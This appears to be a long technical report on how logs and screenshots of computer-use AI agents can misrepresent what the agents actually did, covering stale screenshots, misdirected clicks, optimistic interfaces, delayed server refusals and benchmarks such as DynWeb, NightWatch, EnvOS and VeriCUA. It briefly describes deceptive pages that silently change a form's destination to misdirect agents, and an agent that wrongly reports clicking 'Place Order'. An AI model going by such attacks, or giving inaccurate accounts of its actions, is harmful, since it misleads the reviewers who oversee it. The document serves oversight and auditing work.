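If the task included faxing an X-ray, the inventory suggests that the agent never did it, since the fax tool was never in front. The portal tab is still at the address for a new request, so the agent may not have submitted the request either. Neither clue is conclusive, because an agent with access to the DOM or to scripts may be able to use a tab without bringing it to the front, and some pages accept a form without changing their address.

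An inventory takes up very little space and would also reveal the Chrome window that opened from the email. But it shows only that a tab exists, not what the page contains. It leaves out tabs within a page, processes without a window, and anything on another machine. It also misses a tab that opens and closes between two entries, unless the browser reports each opening and closing as it happens.

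On a shared computer, a full inventory of open tabs and windows would also list the employee's personal tabs. Recording only the windows that the agent used, or that its actions opened, would leave out most of them. The harness would still need permission to detect new windows in programs the agent can't see.

### Full-page captures and the DOM

A browser can usually capture a whole page in one image, including the parts outside the viewport. That image would show the warning about the lapsed policy. It normally leaves collapsed sections closed, though, and may show only a few rows of a list that scrolls inside its own box. It may also miss content that loads only when the user scrolls down. Desktop programs often have no way to produce such an image. As with a continuous video, the image may include things the agent never saw.

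The DOM often includes the text of collapsed sections and the current value of every field, so it can contain information that no picture of the page shows. It may not include text that the page loads only when someone opens a section. The harness also has to save the DOM separately for each tab, because each page's DOM covers only that page.

Charts and documents can also be a problem, because a page may draw them on a canvas, an area of pixels whose contents the DOM doesn't describe. Abrich's software flags these areas and checks them visually. It also has to look inside nested frames, where one page displays another.

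Searching the DOM for an expected value can produce false matches. A page might hold the right amount in a hidden field without displaying it, or a search for "$500" might match "$5000". Abrich's software filters out hidden fields, comments and scripts, and guards against partial matches. A reviewer searching by hand would need to do the same.

The parts of the DOM that the harness keeps also matter. In an earlier version of the paper, Abrich stopped agents partway through a batch of records and restarted them without their memory. The unwrapped agents could see a page's form controls and links but not its text, and they created duplicates in 21 of 32 runs across two models. When Abrich repeated the test with the visible text included, the agents created none in 32 runs. Abrich changed six things at once, so the text may not explain the whole improvement. But in every new run, the saved record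 appeared in the page text before the restarted agent's next save. A reviewer whose log held only form controls and links could easily have missed the record too.

Desktop programs have an accessibility tree, which lists their buttons, fields and text for screen readers and is the nearest equivalent to the DOM. Bedi and colleagues found that agents generally did better with such a tree than with screenshots alone, but the sites in the benchmark give every element a clean, stable label, which real hospital and insurance systems usually don't. Some programs have sparse trees, which Bonacci's Mac driver needs special handling for, so an empty tree doesn't mean the window was empty.

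## Clicks based on an outdated screenshot

The part of a page shown in a screenshot can change before the agent acts on it, because the model usually takes several seconds to choose an action and the page keeps running in the meantime. A screenshot is called stale if it no longer matches the screen when the harness carries out the action. A click based on a stale screenshot may land on something the model never saw.

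Suppose the dental clinic's page lists 2:00, 2:30 and 3:15 as free times on Tuesday. The model receives a screenshot and decides to click 2:30. Before the harness clicks, another patient takes 2:00. The page removes that row and the other two move up, so 3:15 is now where 2:30 was. The harness clicks the position the model gave and selects 3:15.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe this mismatch formally. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s_c is the page's state at the time of the screenshot and s_u is its state when the action takes effect, the action has the wrong target when

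Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

A reviewer with the screenshot and the coordinates can work out the left side, 2:30, but not the right side. The next frame might help if the page highlights the chosen time. But if the harness ran several actions and took only one screenshot at the end, the agent may already have clicked "Confirm" before that screenshot was taken.

Grouping actions also makes the screenshot more likely to be outdated, because the last action in a group relies on a screenshot taken before the first. The agent's own actions can change the page in the meantime. For example, choosing "Other" as the reason for the visit might open a text box that pushes "Confirm" down the page.

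A click can also miss because the model misread an up-to-date screenshot. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases with one definition, in which the model intends to act on one element but its coordinates correspond to a different element on the real display. *Tactile* (2026) lists further causes of failed steps, such as errors in converting coordinates. Misreading is easier for a reviewer to detect, because marking the coordinates on the screenshot will show that the agent clicked the wrong button. If the screenshot was outdated, the same check will seem to confirm that the agent clicked the right one.

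### DynWeb

Jiang and colleagues, of Ohio State University, built a benchmark called DynWeb to test how agents cope with pages that change while they are deciding. It has nine constructed pages, which change on a fixed schedule, and tests on five real sites: eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets. The tests cover three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, so something new appears or existing elements move. On one page, an advertisement loads late and takes the place of the item that the agent has to buy.
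- A value changes but the page otherwise looks the same. In one task, the agent may buy a plane ticket only if it costs $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has looked.
- Something expires, such as a one-time code that stops working before the agent submits it.

The paper illustrates layout changes with the home page of the news site Forbes, which isn't one of the five test sites. The page first appears normally, and the agent decides to click a link to continue reading. An advertisement then loads and covers part of the link, so the click lands on the advertisement and opens the advertiser's page. A person would probably have noticed the advertisement in time.

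Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents. Seven click at screen coordinates, and three specify the target element, such as a particular link in the DOM.

| Agents | Layout (5 cases) | Values (7 cases) | Expiry (2 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that click coordinates | All failed every case | All failed every case | All failed both |
| Three that name elements | None failed | All failed every case | All failed both |

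When an agent names an element, the browser can find it even if it has moved. If the element has disappeared, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. How the agent acts matters more than how it reads the page. One agent, Midscene, reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed all five layout cases.

Naming the element didn't help when a value changed, because the right button was still there. The plane ticket would be particularly difficult for a reviewer, because the screenshot shows a price of $500, the agent clicks the correct button, and the next page doesn't display the new price. Every screenshot is consistent with a purchase within the limit, although the ticket cost $700. An expired code is usually easier to spot, since the site rejects it and asks for another.

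These results don't show how often ordinary clicks go wrong, because the constructed pages are designed to change at the worst moment. Some tests on real sites are also strict. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, the agent fails if the price it reports is a few seconds out of date, which most users wouldn't mind.

### How often the screen changes first

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between screenshot and action on ten OSWorld tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 on a virtual Ubuntu desktop. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The sample is small and covers only one model, and other models may be faster or slower.

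How much such a delay matters depends on the page. If changes happen at random, once every m seconds on average, the chance of at least one change during a delay of Δ seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−Δ/m)

If the clinic's list of free times changes once every ten minutes, there is about a 1.1% chance that it will change during a 6.51-second delay between the screenshot and the click. A rotating advertisement that changes every five seconds would always change at least once during that delay.

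*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) measured how often this happens by running an agent on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified and recording the screen ten times a second. In 17.4% of steps, the screen changed noticeably between the screenshot and the action. Most of these changes were elsewhere on the screen. Among actions that had a target, the area around it had changed in only 1.2%.

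If the second figure also held for committing steps, the target would change before about one committing click in 80. This is a rough estimate, and it may be too high because a changed area doesn't always mean a different button. But Su and colleagues describe OSWorld as largely static, and the rate could easily be higher on a busy booking site or in a shared document.

### Checks before acting

Jiang and colleagues propose a check that starts when the agent receives the page. While the model is deciding, the browser records any relevant changes to the DOM or the layout. Just before the action, the harness reads that record. If it contains any changes, the harness cancels the action and notifies the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

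The researchers added the check to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. The failure rate fell from 100% to 0%. Simply warning the model that pages may change made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, while the model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to reason.

The page can still change between the check and the click, because browsers don't offer a way to freeze a page while an agent acts. Jiang and colleagues measured this gap at about 0.13 seconds. When they tried to time page changes to fall within it, they succeeded in two of 1,000 trials with one timing strategy and three of 1,000 with another. Accidental changes would fall within it even less often on most pages. If a list changed every ten minutes, this would happen about once in 4,600 clicks.

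The 0% figure covers only wrong actions, so a cancelled purchase counts as a success for the check even though the agent hasn't bought anything. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses, but they don't report how many. On a page with live prices, a check this cautious might rarely let the agent act.

Xu tested a check that also works on the desktop. It takes a new screenshot just before the click, compares it with the one the model used, and looks for new windows. It caught all 180 visible changes in the test and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. Xu reports that it adds less than 0.1 seconds per action.

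The check did less well when Su and colleagues reproduced it for comparison with their own system. On OSWorld-Verified, it took 1.4 seconds per click and cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps, with little effect on the success rate. On DynaCU-Bench, the benchmark of moving pages, it lowered the success rate from 39.5% to 33.3% with one model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with another. Results varied by several points from run to run, so the second drop in particular could be chance. Su and colleagues attribute the drops to the check's reliance on comparing pixels, which can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. That seems right, since many of those pages refresh all the time.

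If a check finds a change, the obvious response is to give the model a new screenshot and let it decide again, but the screen may change again while it does. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares three responses for an agent that has to click a slowly moving balloon. The table shows how many of 100 attempts succeeded. It also includes a page where a banner appears and moves a button.

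| Change | Keep the original click | Ask the model again | Update only the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Banner moves a button | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Office software is usually more like the last two rows, so asking the model again will often be good enough. Updating the position is much faster because it doesn't need another call to the model, but Chen and Wang had to write separate update rules for each task. Updating also won't help when the right action has changed, for example when a price has risen above the user's limit.

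After an update of this kind, the action log should contain the requested position, the updated position, and the reason for the change.

### NightWatch

Su and colleagues' own system, NightWatch, watches the screen throughout the session. It uses a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, which is cheap enough to run alongside the agent. When the screen changes, the small model answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the element the agent is about to click is still there. Simple rules then turn the answers into one of three interventions:

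- Interrupt: if a new dialog, error or page appears while the main model is reasoning, NightWatch cancels the reasoning and starts the step again with the current screen.
- Void: if the target has disappeared, changed or become covered by the time the action is ready, NightWatch discards the action.
- Wake: after an action, NightWatch takes the next screenshot as soon as the screen seems to have settled, so the harness doesn't need a fixed wait.

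In one colour-matching game, the agent decided to click a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square, and the agent chose correctly from the new screen.

Su and colleagues tested NightWatch with two main models, on the 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks and on 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't need sound. They ran each task three times. The times in the table are averages per OSWorld-Verified task.

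| Main model and method | OSWorld-Verified success | Total time | Time outside reasoning | DynaCU-Bench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, fixed waits | 66.3% | 666.0 s | 197.4 s | 39.5% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, NightWatch | 68.0% | 614.7 s | 132.7 s | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fixed waits | 56.3% | 701.9 s | 190.2 s | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, NightWatch | 58.7% | 625.4 s | 111.9 s | 34.7% |

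NightWatch cut the time spent outside the main model's reasoning by 33% and 41%. Total time fell by only 8% and 11%, because reasoning takes up most of a session. The evidence that NightWatch improves success is weaker, because the largest gain, 4.7 points on DynaCU-Bench, is about the same size as the variation between runs.

On OSWorld-Verified, nearly all the benefit came from shorter waits. NightWatch discarded 0.03 actions per task there, or about one action every 33 tasks. On DynaCU-Bench, with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, it discarded 0.76 per task. When Su and colleagues stopped it from discarding actions, the share of actions whose target area had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. That share is more informative about misdirected clicks than the success rates are.

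NightWatch can't help much when the screen changes faster than the main model can respond. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash as the main model, 21 of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks failed in every run, with or without NightWatch. On those tasks the model needed about nine seconds per step, often longer than the relevant message or game position lasted.

A harness that uses NightWatch should log each intervention. When NightWatch interrupts the main model, it removes the cancelled reasoning from the agent's history, so a reviewer who has only the conversation wouldn't know that the agent had started to do something else.

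### Identical frames with different destinations

Neither NightWatch nor a comparison of screenshots can detect a change that doesn't show on the screen. Xu tested this with 45 trials in which only the destination of a form changed after the agent took its screenshot. The screenshot comparison raised an alarm in one trial, because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. A reviewer couldn't detect the change from both screenshots or from continuous video either.

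This could also happen without bad intent. Suppose the clinic has two branches that share a booking form. If a script selects the branch after the page has loaded, the form could start sending bookings to the other branch without any visible change.

The destination is in the DOM, so the harness can read it there. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that does this before any action that needs approval. It reads the real destination, recipient and amount from the form and shows them to the user in a part of the browser that the page can't alter. Immediately before carrying out an approved action, the browser checks that the action hasn't changed.

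Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios with several open-weight models. Most attacks succeeded without the card and none succeeded with it. The card didn't block any legitimate actions, and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The attacks included several kinds of deception, so the result isn't limited to forms that change after approval.

If the harness saves the destination it read, a reviewer can compare that destination with the address in the network log. The log alone would also show where the data went, but only after the browser had sent it.

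### Recording the element that received the click

When the agent clicks 3:15 by mistake, the evidence wrongly suggests that it clicked 2:30. The last screenshot shows 2:30 under the click, the coordinates in the action log match that screenshot, and the model's statement of intent might be "Click the 2:30 slot". The model based both the coordinates and the statement on that outdated screenshot, so their agreement with it doesn't confirm which slot the agent clicked.

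The agent's closing message has the same weakness. In 45 of Xu's trials, another window covered the "Place Order" button after the screenshot. Claude clicked on that window every time, but consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order". Its screenshot showed "Place Order" there, so it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

To find out what the agent clicked, a reviewer needs evidence from the program that received the click. A browser delivers each click to the topmost element at that point, and the harness can add a small script to the page to record that element. Some tools that replay website visits already store it along with the coordinates.

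For the clinic's list of times, the log might look like this:

| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:31.2 | Screenshot | Button "2:30" at (412, 388) |
| 10:02:35.0 | Page changed | Row "2:00" removed |
| 10:02:37.6 | Click requested | (412, 388), "Click the 2:30 slot" |
| 10:02:37.7 | Click received | Button "3:15" |

The last line answers the question and also shows that the page moved after the screenshot, so the model didn't just misread the list. With logs like this, a reviewer could find similar mistakes in hundreds of sessions by searching for clicks where the requested and actual elements differ.

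Software testers have long dealt with this problem. According to *Auto-waiting*, a page in the manual for the browser automation tool Playwright, the tool makes several checks before it clicks a named element. The element must have stayed in the same position for at least two animation frames, and nothing else may be in the way of the click. Developers can skip the second check by forcing the click. Playwright allows this because some pages deliberately cover a button when the pointer moves over it, and the tool can't distinguish that from a fault. A log should therefore record whether the harness forced a click. If an agent supplies only coordinates, the tool has no named element to compare with whatever is at that point.

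An error message in a Firefox bug report by the user barancev would be a good model for a log entry. It lists the intended target of the click, the exact point clicked, and the element covering the target. The harness could save the same three details for every click, including successful ones.

Recording the element when the click arrives is better than looking it up just beforehand, because the page could change in between. For a similar reason, Chen and Wang treat the agent's final decision and the application's receipt of the action as separate events. They describe two runs in which the agent tried to click a notification that had disappeared. In both, the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the latest screenshot. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent's decision was final, so the harness needed to deliver the click faster. In the other, it disappeared before the decision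 but was still visible in the latest screenshot, so the agent needed a more recent one. To distinguish the two cases, a developer would need separate timestamps for the change, the screenshot, the decision and the click.

Keystrokes can reach the wrong element in the same way, because a new dialog can take keyboard focus while the model is deciding. If the agent then presses Enter to submit the booking form, it may accept the dialog instead. This is another reason to log the focused element with each key press.

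This method works best on ordinary web pages. Each nested frame needs its own script, and when the click lands on a button drawn on a canvas, the browser can identify only the canvas. In desktop programs, the harness can look up the position in the accessibility tree, if the program has a detailed one. Where these methods can't identify the element, a reasonable substitute is a small picture of the area around the pointer, taken just before the click. It takes little storage and would be a fraction of a second old, compared with several seconds for the model's screenshot.

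The name of the element isn't enough when a value has changed. In the plane ticket test, the log would correctly show that the agent clicked the purchase button, but the reviewer also needs the price at that moment. Saving the visible text of the page at each committing step would reveal the $700, provided the page had already updated. (A price can also change on the server while the page still shows the old one, a problem covered under "Confirmation pages and what the server stored".)

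## Confirmation pages and what the server stored

Even when the screenshot is current and the agent clicks the right button, the server may store something different from what the next page shows. Many pages display a confirmation only after the server replies that the save worked, so the confirmation is good evidence of a save. Others display it before any reply arrives, or after a reply that doesn't fully support the confirmation text. A page can also show an error even though the server saved the record.

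### Optimistic interfaces

An optimistic interface shows a change as done before the server has accepted it. Developers build pages this way because most requests succeed and waiting for each reply makes a site feel slow. React, a widely used library for building web pages, has a built-in function for this. According to the documentation page React's *useOptimistic*, an update works like this:

1. The user clicks, and the page immediately shows the new value.
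2. The browser sends the request. The page keeps showing the new value while it waits.
3. If the save succeeds, the page switches to the value that the server returned.
4. If the save fails, the page goes back to the old value.

A screenshot taken during step 2 looks the same whether the server is about to accept the change or refuse it.

Some pages mark changes that the server hasn't confirmed. In one of React's examples, a new list item is labeled "(Adding...)" until the server replies. In another, a "like" button fills in at once with no label. A reviewer who sees a label like "(Adding...)" knows that the save was still pending, but a missing label is little evidence that the save had finished. A failed save can be just as hard to notice, because the page shows an error message only if the developer has written code for one. Otherwise the page just goes back to showing the old value.

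The simulated saves in these examples take about a second. A harness that captures the screen half a second after a click, as in Anthropic's sample code, would record the temporary value, while one that waits three seconds, as in the OSWorld command, would record the final value.

Payments are probably less likely than other actions to appear complete before the server confirms them. *Instant UI with useOptimistic*, a page from a programming course, advises developers never to use optimistic updates for payments, because the user must see the real confirmation. But the technique is used for more than "like" buttons. Epic React's *How React Suspense Works Under the Hood* uses it for the status line of a flight-booking form.

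### A rejection that arrives too late

Suppose the dental clinic's site has an optimistic booking page. The server checks each booking with a separate scheduling system, which is slow that morning. Another patient has just taken the 2:30 slot. The harness waits one second before each screenshot, and the model takes 6.5 seconds to choose an action, about the average Xu measured.

| Seconds after the click | What happens | What the screenshots show |
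|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The agent clicks "Confirm" and the page shows "Booked: Tuesday 2:30" | – |
| 0.2 | The request reaches the server, which contacts the scheduling system | – |
| 1.0 | The harness captures the screen | "Booked: Tuesday 2:30" |
| 7.5 | The agent clicks "Home" and the home page replaces the booking page | – |
| 8.5 | The harness captures the screen | The home page |
| 9.0 | The server refuses the booking because the slot has gone | – |
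| 15.0 | The model reports that it has booked the appointment | – |

The site changes pages without a full reload, so the browser still receives the refusal at 9.0 seconds. But the code that would have displayed it belonged to the booking page, which is no longer open, so the record contains a clear screenshot of a booking that doesn't exist and no sign of the refusal.

The screenshots would have missed a faster refusal too. If it had arrived at three seconds, the booking page would have gone back to showing the slot as unbooked while the model was still generating its next action, but the harness didn't take another screenshot until the agent had left the page. A harness that takes screenshots this way misses any refusal that arrives after the first screenshot if the agent's next action leaves the page.

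A network log would show the refusal, probably with reply code 409 (conflict). If the page had fully reloaded, the browser might have dropped the connection before the reply arrived, and the log would show an unfinished request that the server could have accepted or refused.

The harness could prevent most of these cases by waiting for the server to reply before taking the screenshot that follows a committing step. The wait needs a time limit, because some pages keep a connection open permanently, but it would add only a few seconds to the one or two steps that need it.

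### Lost replies

A server can also save a record without its reply reaching the browser. The page then shows an error or keeps loading, just as it would if the request had never arrived, so the agent can't tell from that page whether to try again. If the first attempt worked, retrying creates a duplicate. Otherwise, nothing is saved unless the agent retries.

Abrich tested this by dropping replies after the server had saved a record. The same set of 48 runs also included expired sessions and extra sign-in checks. Without Abrich's software, Gemini 4 created duplicate records in nine of the runs, all after a dropped reply. With the software, which looks for the record before trying again, there were none. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because the unassisted agent could see a page's buttons and fields but not its text.

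A page that is working correctly can cause the same confusion. ServiceNow's software may show a blank form after a successful submission, and Abrich added a note about this to the agents' instructions after a trial run. A reviewer could easily mistake the blank form for a failed save.

Some sites attach a unique code to each submission so the server can recognise and ignore a repeat. A second click is then harmless, but the screenshots would again look the same.

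### Requests accepted for later

A server can also reply before it has done the work. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) sets out the current rules for HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange requests and replies. One standard reply code is 202, "Accepted". According to *2××*, a reference page that reproduces the standard's wording, this code means the server has accepted the request but hasn't finished processing it, and may still refuse it later.

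HTTP has no way to send a second reply code once the work is done. The result has to come by another route, and *202 Accepted* suggests an email or a page where the user can check progress. The standard's example is a job that runs once a day. If the clinic processed its bookings every evening, the agent's session could end at 10:03 and the refusal could come at 18:00, too late for any log of the session to include it.

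The developer chooses the wording of the page. After a 202, one clinic might show "We have received your request" and another "Your appointment is confirmed". The first is accurate, but an agent may still mistake it for a booking.

The server's reply code is more precise than the confirmation page. For deletions, the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) quotes an earlier edition of the standard, which recommends 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet, and 204 or 200 if it has. A reviewer with a network log can therefore search for committing steps that returned a 202 and check whether the server later completed them. The search won't find every delayed request, since developers can send a 200 for a job that is still waiting.

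### Cached pages and altered values

A cache keeps earlier replies so that a browser can reuse them without contacting the server. *HTTP Caching* (2022), a companion standard, defines the headers that control this. If the clinic lets browsers reuse its list of appointments for 60 seconds, an agent that opens the list, makes a booking and returns 20 seconds later may see the old list, which lacks the new booking. It might then book again. The second booking would look justified from the screenshot, although the server had saved the first. Replies normally carry the date and time when the server produced them, so a network log can show that the page was older than the booking.

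Servers may also change values as they save them, such as by rounding a time, shortening a long note or converting a phone number to a standard format. In an example from React's documentation, the page shows "b" before the server responds, then changes to "c" when the server returns "c". A screenshot taken before the response would show the value the agent entered, not the one the server saved.

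Abrich describes a case in which Vikunja, a to-do list program, silently removed date words from task titles. If the clinic's office agent entered "Call the lab tomorrow about the crown", Vikunja might save "Call the lab about the crown". The program probably interprets such words as a due date, so the information may not be lost, but the title no longer matches what the agent typed.

The example comes from a test of 60 tasks on four web applications after software upgrades. Abrich checked the results through the applications' programming interfaces. Stagehand, an automation tool using GPT-5.4, reported 58 tasks as complete, but two of those were wrong. Gemini 4 and Claude 5.5, working without Abrich's software, also made two silent errors each, for a total of six in 180 runs. Abrich doesn't say how many of the six involved altered titles.

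An altered title is easier to catch than a late refusal, because the task list would probably show it. But the reviewer has to compare the list with the text in the action log, since a shortened title looks normal by itself.

### EnvOS: a clinic session moves

A confirmation can also be accurate but misleading if the agent based its decision on a record that has since changed. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated office software.

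In the first experiment, the agent uses a mailbox, a calendar and a booking portal to choose and confirm an appointment. The right clinic depends on the location of a session listed in the portal. Each run follows the same sequence:

1. The agent opens the page that lists the session's location.
2. When the agent next sends a request to the booking form, the software changes the location in the database, without any announcement.
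3. The agent fills in the form and reaches a review page.
4. The agent confirms, and a scoring program compares the saved booking with the new location.

The stale screenshots in the previous section were a few seconds old. Here, the outdated value comes from a page the agent read several steps earlier and has no particular reason to reopen.

Kadu and colleagues prepared 16 versions of the task and gave each one to Claude Opus 5 three times, with a different review page each time. The agent could return to the session's record in every run.

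| What the review page adds | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the session, with a link to its record | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, with the current location | 15 of 16 |

All the failures with the first two pages were bookings based on the old location. The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with the reminder. In the one failure with the third page, the agent never completed a booking.

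With the first page, a reviewer of the run would see the old location, a form that agrees with it and a completed booking. Each screenshot would be accurate when it was taken, but none would show that the session had moved. The second page would show that the agent had skipped a check, but not that the check mattered. The third page would help the agent most and also leave the best evidence, because the screenshot would show the new location, next to a booking for the old one if the agent had ignored it.

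The agent received the text of each page as well as a screenshot, so trouble reading the screenshots doesn't explain the failures. The current location wasn't on any page it opened.

### EnvOS: an insurance limit changes

In the second experiment, the agent approves an insurance claim. The correct amount is

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

In one of the ten claims, the patient asks for 4,206.18 and the deductible is 350, which leaves 3,856.18. The policy's limit is 6,725 when the agent first looks, so all of that seems payable. The limit then falls to 1,700. An agent that relies on the old limit approves 2,156.18 too much, and the software doesn't let the agent change an approval afterwards.

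Each model handled every claim twice, once with nothing extra on the review page and once with the current policy record on it. The page showed the new limit, but the agent had to do the calculation.

| Model | Nothing extra | Current policy shown | Claims where only the second succeeded | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 | 0.0078 |
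| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 | 0.0625 |

When the page had nothing extra on it, Opus reopened the policy record after the change in all ten runs, while Sonnet did so in only one. In the other nine runs, Sonnet never opened a page that showed the new limit, so a reviewer couldn't have found it in the screenshots.

With the policy shown, Sonnet failed once, only because it put extra words before the required line in its final report. It had approved the right amount. Gemini's five failures with the policy shown were also less serious than they look, because it ran out of its 40 permitted actions without approving anything, and someone will notice an unfinished claim. Without the policy, it had approved the wrong amount in nine of ten runs.

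Opus got a perfect score here but scored 0 on the clinic task. The insurance instructions required the agent to use the limit "as it stands when you approve", wording with no equivalent in the clinic task. This could well be why Opus checked again, but the researchers didn't vary the instructions, so the experiments can't confirm it.

### How far the EnvOS results go

The p-values come from a sign test, which uses only the tasks where one review page succeeded and the other failed. If there are n such tasks and they all favour the same page, then

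p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

Comparing the current location with the reminder gives n = 13 and p = 0.00024, or 0.0029 after correction for all 12 tests in the paper, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. Comparing the reminder with nothing gives n = 2 and p = 0.5. The reminder may help a little or not at all.

The evidence for Sonnet on the insurance task is weaker. The result passed the test that Kadu and colleagues had planned, but the same correction raises p to 0.078. They chose the group of 12 tests after seeing the insurance results, and they treat the correction as an extra check. They also planned the Gemini runs after seeing the Claude results. A separate clinic experiment with Sonnet reached its deadline with 21 of 51 runs counted, and they draw no conclusion from it.

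Each combination of task, model and page had only one counted run, so the results don't show how much a model varies from one attempt to the next. Showing the current location could help by contradicting what the agent remembers or by saving a few of the 48 permitted actions, and the design can't separate these effects.

The experiments also can't show how often this happens in real work, because every change to a relevant record came at the worst moment. Most clinic sessions don't move while someone is booking them. The risk is probably highest where many people edit the same records and tasks take a long time.

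### Page served, frame delivered, record committed

Kadu and colleagues keep separate logs of the pages that the software served, the frames that reached the model, and the record that the agent committed. A typical insurance run might look like this, with gaps close to the median ones in the study:

| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Page served | Policy record, limit 6,725 |
| 1 s | Frame delivered | Text and picture of that page |
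| 20 s | Record changed | Limit now 1,700 |
| 96 s | Record committed | Approval of 3,856.18 |

The committed record alone shows that the approval was wrong, but not why. The agent could have used the old limit or ignored the limit, since both give 3,856.18. If the change had come before the agent opened the policy, the old limit couldn't have caused the error.

A log of served pages helps establish the order of events, but a page can leave the server without reaching the model. In these experiments, the Claude models had to open each screenshot with a file-reading tool. According to the logs, Opus did so at all 357 steps of its insurance runs, but Sonnet did so at only 217 of 297. Sonnet still received the text of each page, but a reviewer who assumed it had seen every saved screenshot would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

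Even a delivered frame doesn't prove that the model noticed or used the number in it, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Separate logs do let them exclude runs in which the change came at the wrong time or the promised information never arrived. Otherwise they might blame the agent for a fault in the test. They found 11 defects in their own system during development, and had already scored runs with the faulty code for seven of them. (They also tested the system with deliberately corrupted records, which come up under "A combined session log: what each source adds and costs".)

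Outside a laboratory, different people hold these logs. The harness can record which frames it delivered, and the browser can record which pages it received, but the site's owner usually holds the history of the stored record. A patient who wanted to know when the session moved would have to ask the clinic, which could look it up.

### The withdrawn finding about duplicates

Hidden server state can also cause less trouble than it first appears to. Abrich has withdrawn the finding, mentioned under "Other tabs, background windows and the rest of the page", that restarted agents often duplicate records after a crash. The duplicates disappeared in a repeat where the agents could read the page text.

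In the original test, agents using Abrich's software created no duplicates, which seemed to show that agents need a separate log to recover safely. Telling the other agents to search for each record before creating it reduced the runs with duplicates from 21 of 32 to 10 of 32, mostly because runs now ended with missing records or unfinished work instead.

The repeat, which Abrich planned in advance, used the 16 original tasks and 16 new ones. It compared agents with no help, agents told to search first, and agents with Abrich's software. All of them could keep notes, which the crash erased. Every group saved every record exactly once in all 32 runs. For the 32 restarted agents in each group without the software, the saved record appeared in the text of the first page 20 times, and after the agent opened a list or a search page 12 times. The software's remaining advantage was that it needed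 only 100 calls to the model, compared with 280 for agents with no help and 462 for those told to search first.

Zero duplicates in 32 runs doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If the true rate were about 9%, the chance of seeing none would still be (1 − 0.09)³², or about 5%. The test was also fairly easy, because one agent worked alone, each record had a unique reference code, the crash came just after a confirmed save, and the application listed the record in plain text. Even so, the correction is convincing, particularly as Abrich's company sells the software that the original result favoured. In an ordinary application, opening the list of saved records will often show what the server stored.

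The three kinds of case that Abrich thinks still escape every screen could all arise at the clinic:

- **Delayed saves:** If the clinic processes bookings in the evening, an agent that checks the list at noon will find nothing. Abrich also counts lost replies here.
- **Several workers on one job:** Two agents working through the same list of patients could both see that a patient has no appointment, and both book one.
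- **Records that no list or search shows:** The clinic's software might send a referral to a laboratory without keeping a visible list of referrals.

Abrich has tested only the first of these three cases, by dropping replies, and the agents in that test couldn't read the page text. The nine duplicates they made might disappear in a fairer test, as the crash duplicates did. For all three cases, Abrich recommends writing each planned save to a log on disk before carrying it out, then looking up the record by its own identifier. A restarted agent or a reviewer could at least see from the log that a referral might already have gone out.

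## The same runs judged from screenshots and from the machine's state

Any of the gaps described so far can hide a committing step. The most direct way to measure how often this happens is to judge each run twice, once from the screenshots and once from the files, databases and settings the agent left behind, and count the disagreements.

Researchers who train and test agents have to label thousands of runs as successes or failures, so they build automatic judges, usually language models that can read images, and compare the judges' verdicts with a reference answer. A judge can pass a failed run, which leaves the error undetected, or fail a successful one, which might lead someone to repeat a payment that had already gone through.

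### VeriCUA on the live machine

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a checker that starts work when the agent has finished:

1. It looks around the application to learn where the data is.
2. It turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements.
3. It checks each requirement by examining the screen or by reading files and databases, without changing anything.
4. Fixed rules combine the findings into a verdict. The agent's own claim of success never counts as proof, and the checker abstains if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

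The researchers compared VeriCUA with a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a script that a model writes for each task to inspect the machine. All three used Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The reference answers came from each benchmark's official grading program. AndroidWorld consists of phone tasks, and ScienceBoard uses scientific desktop software.

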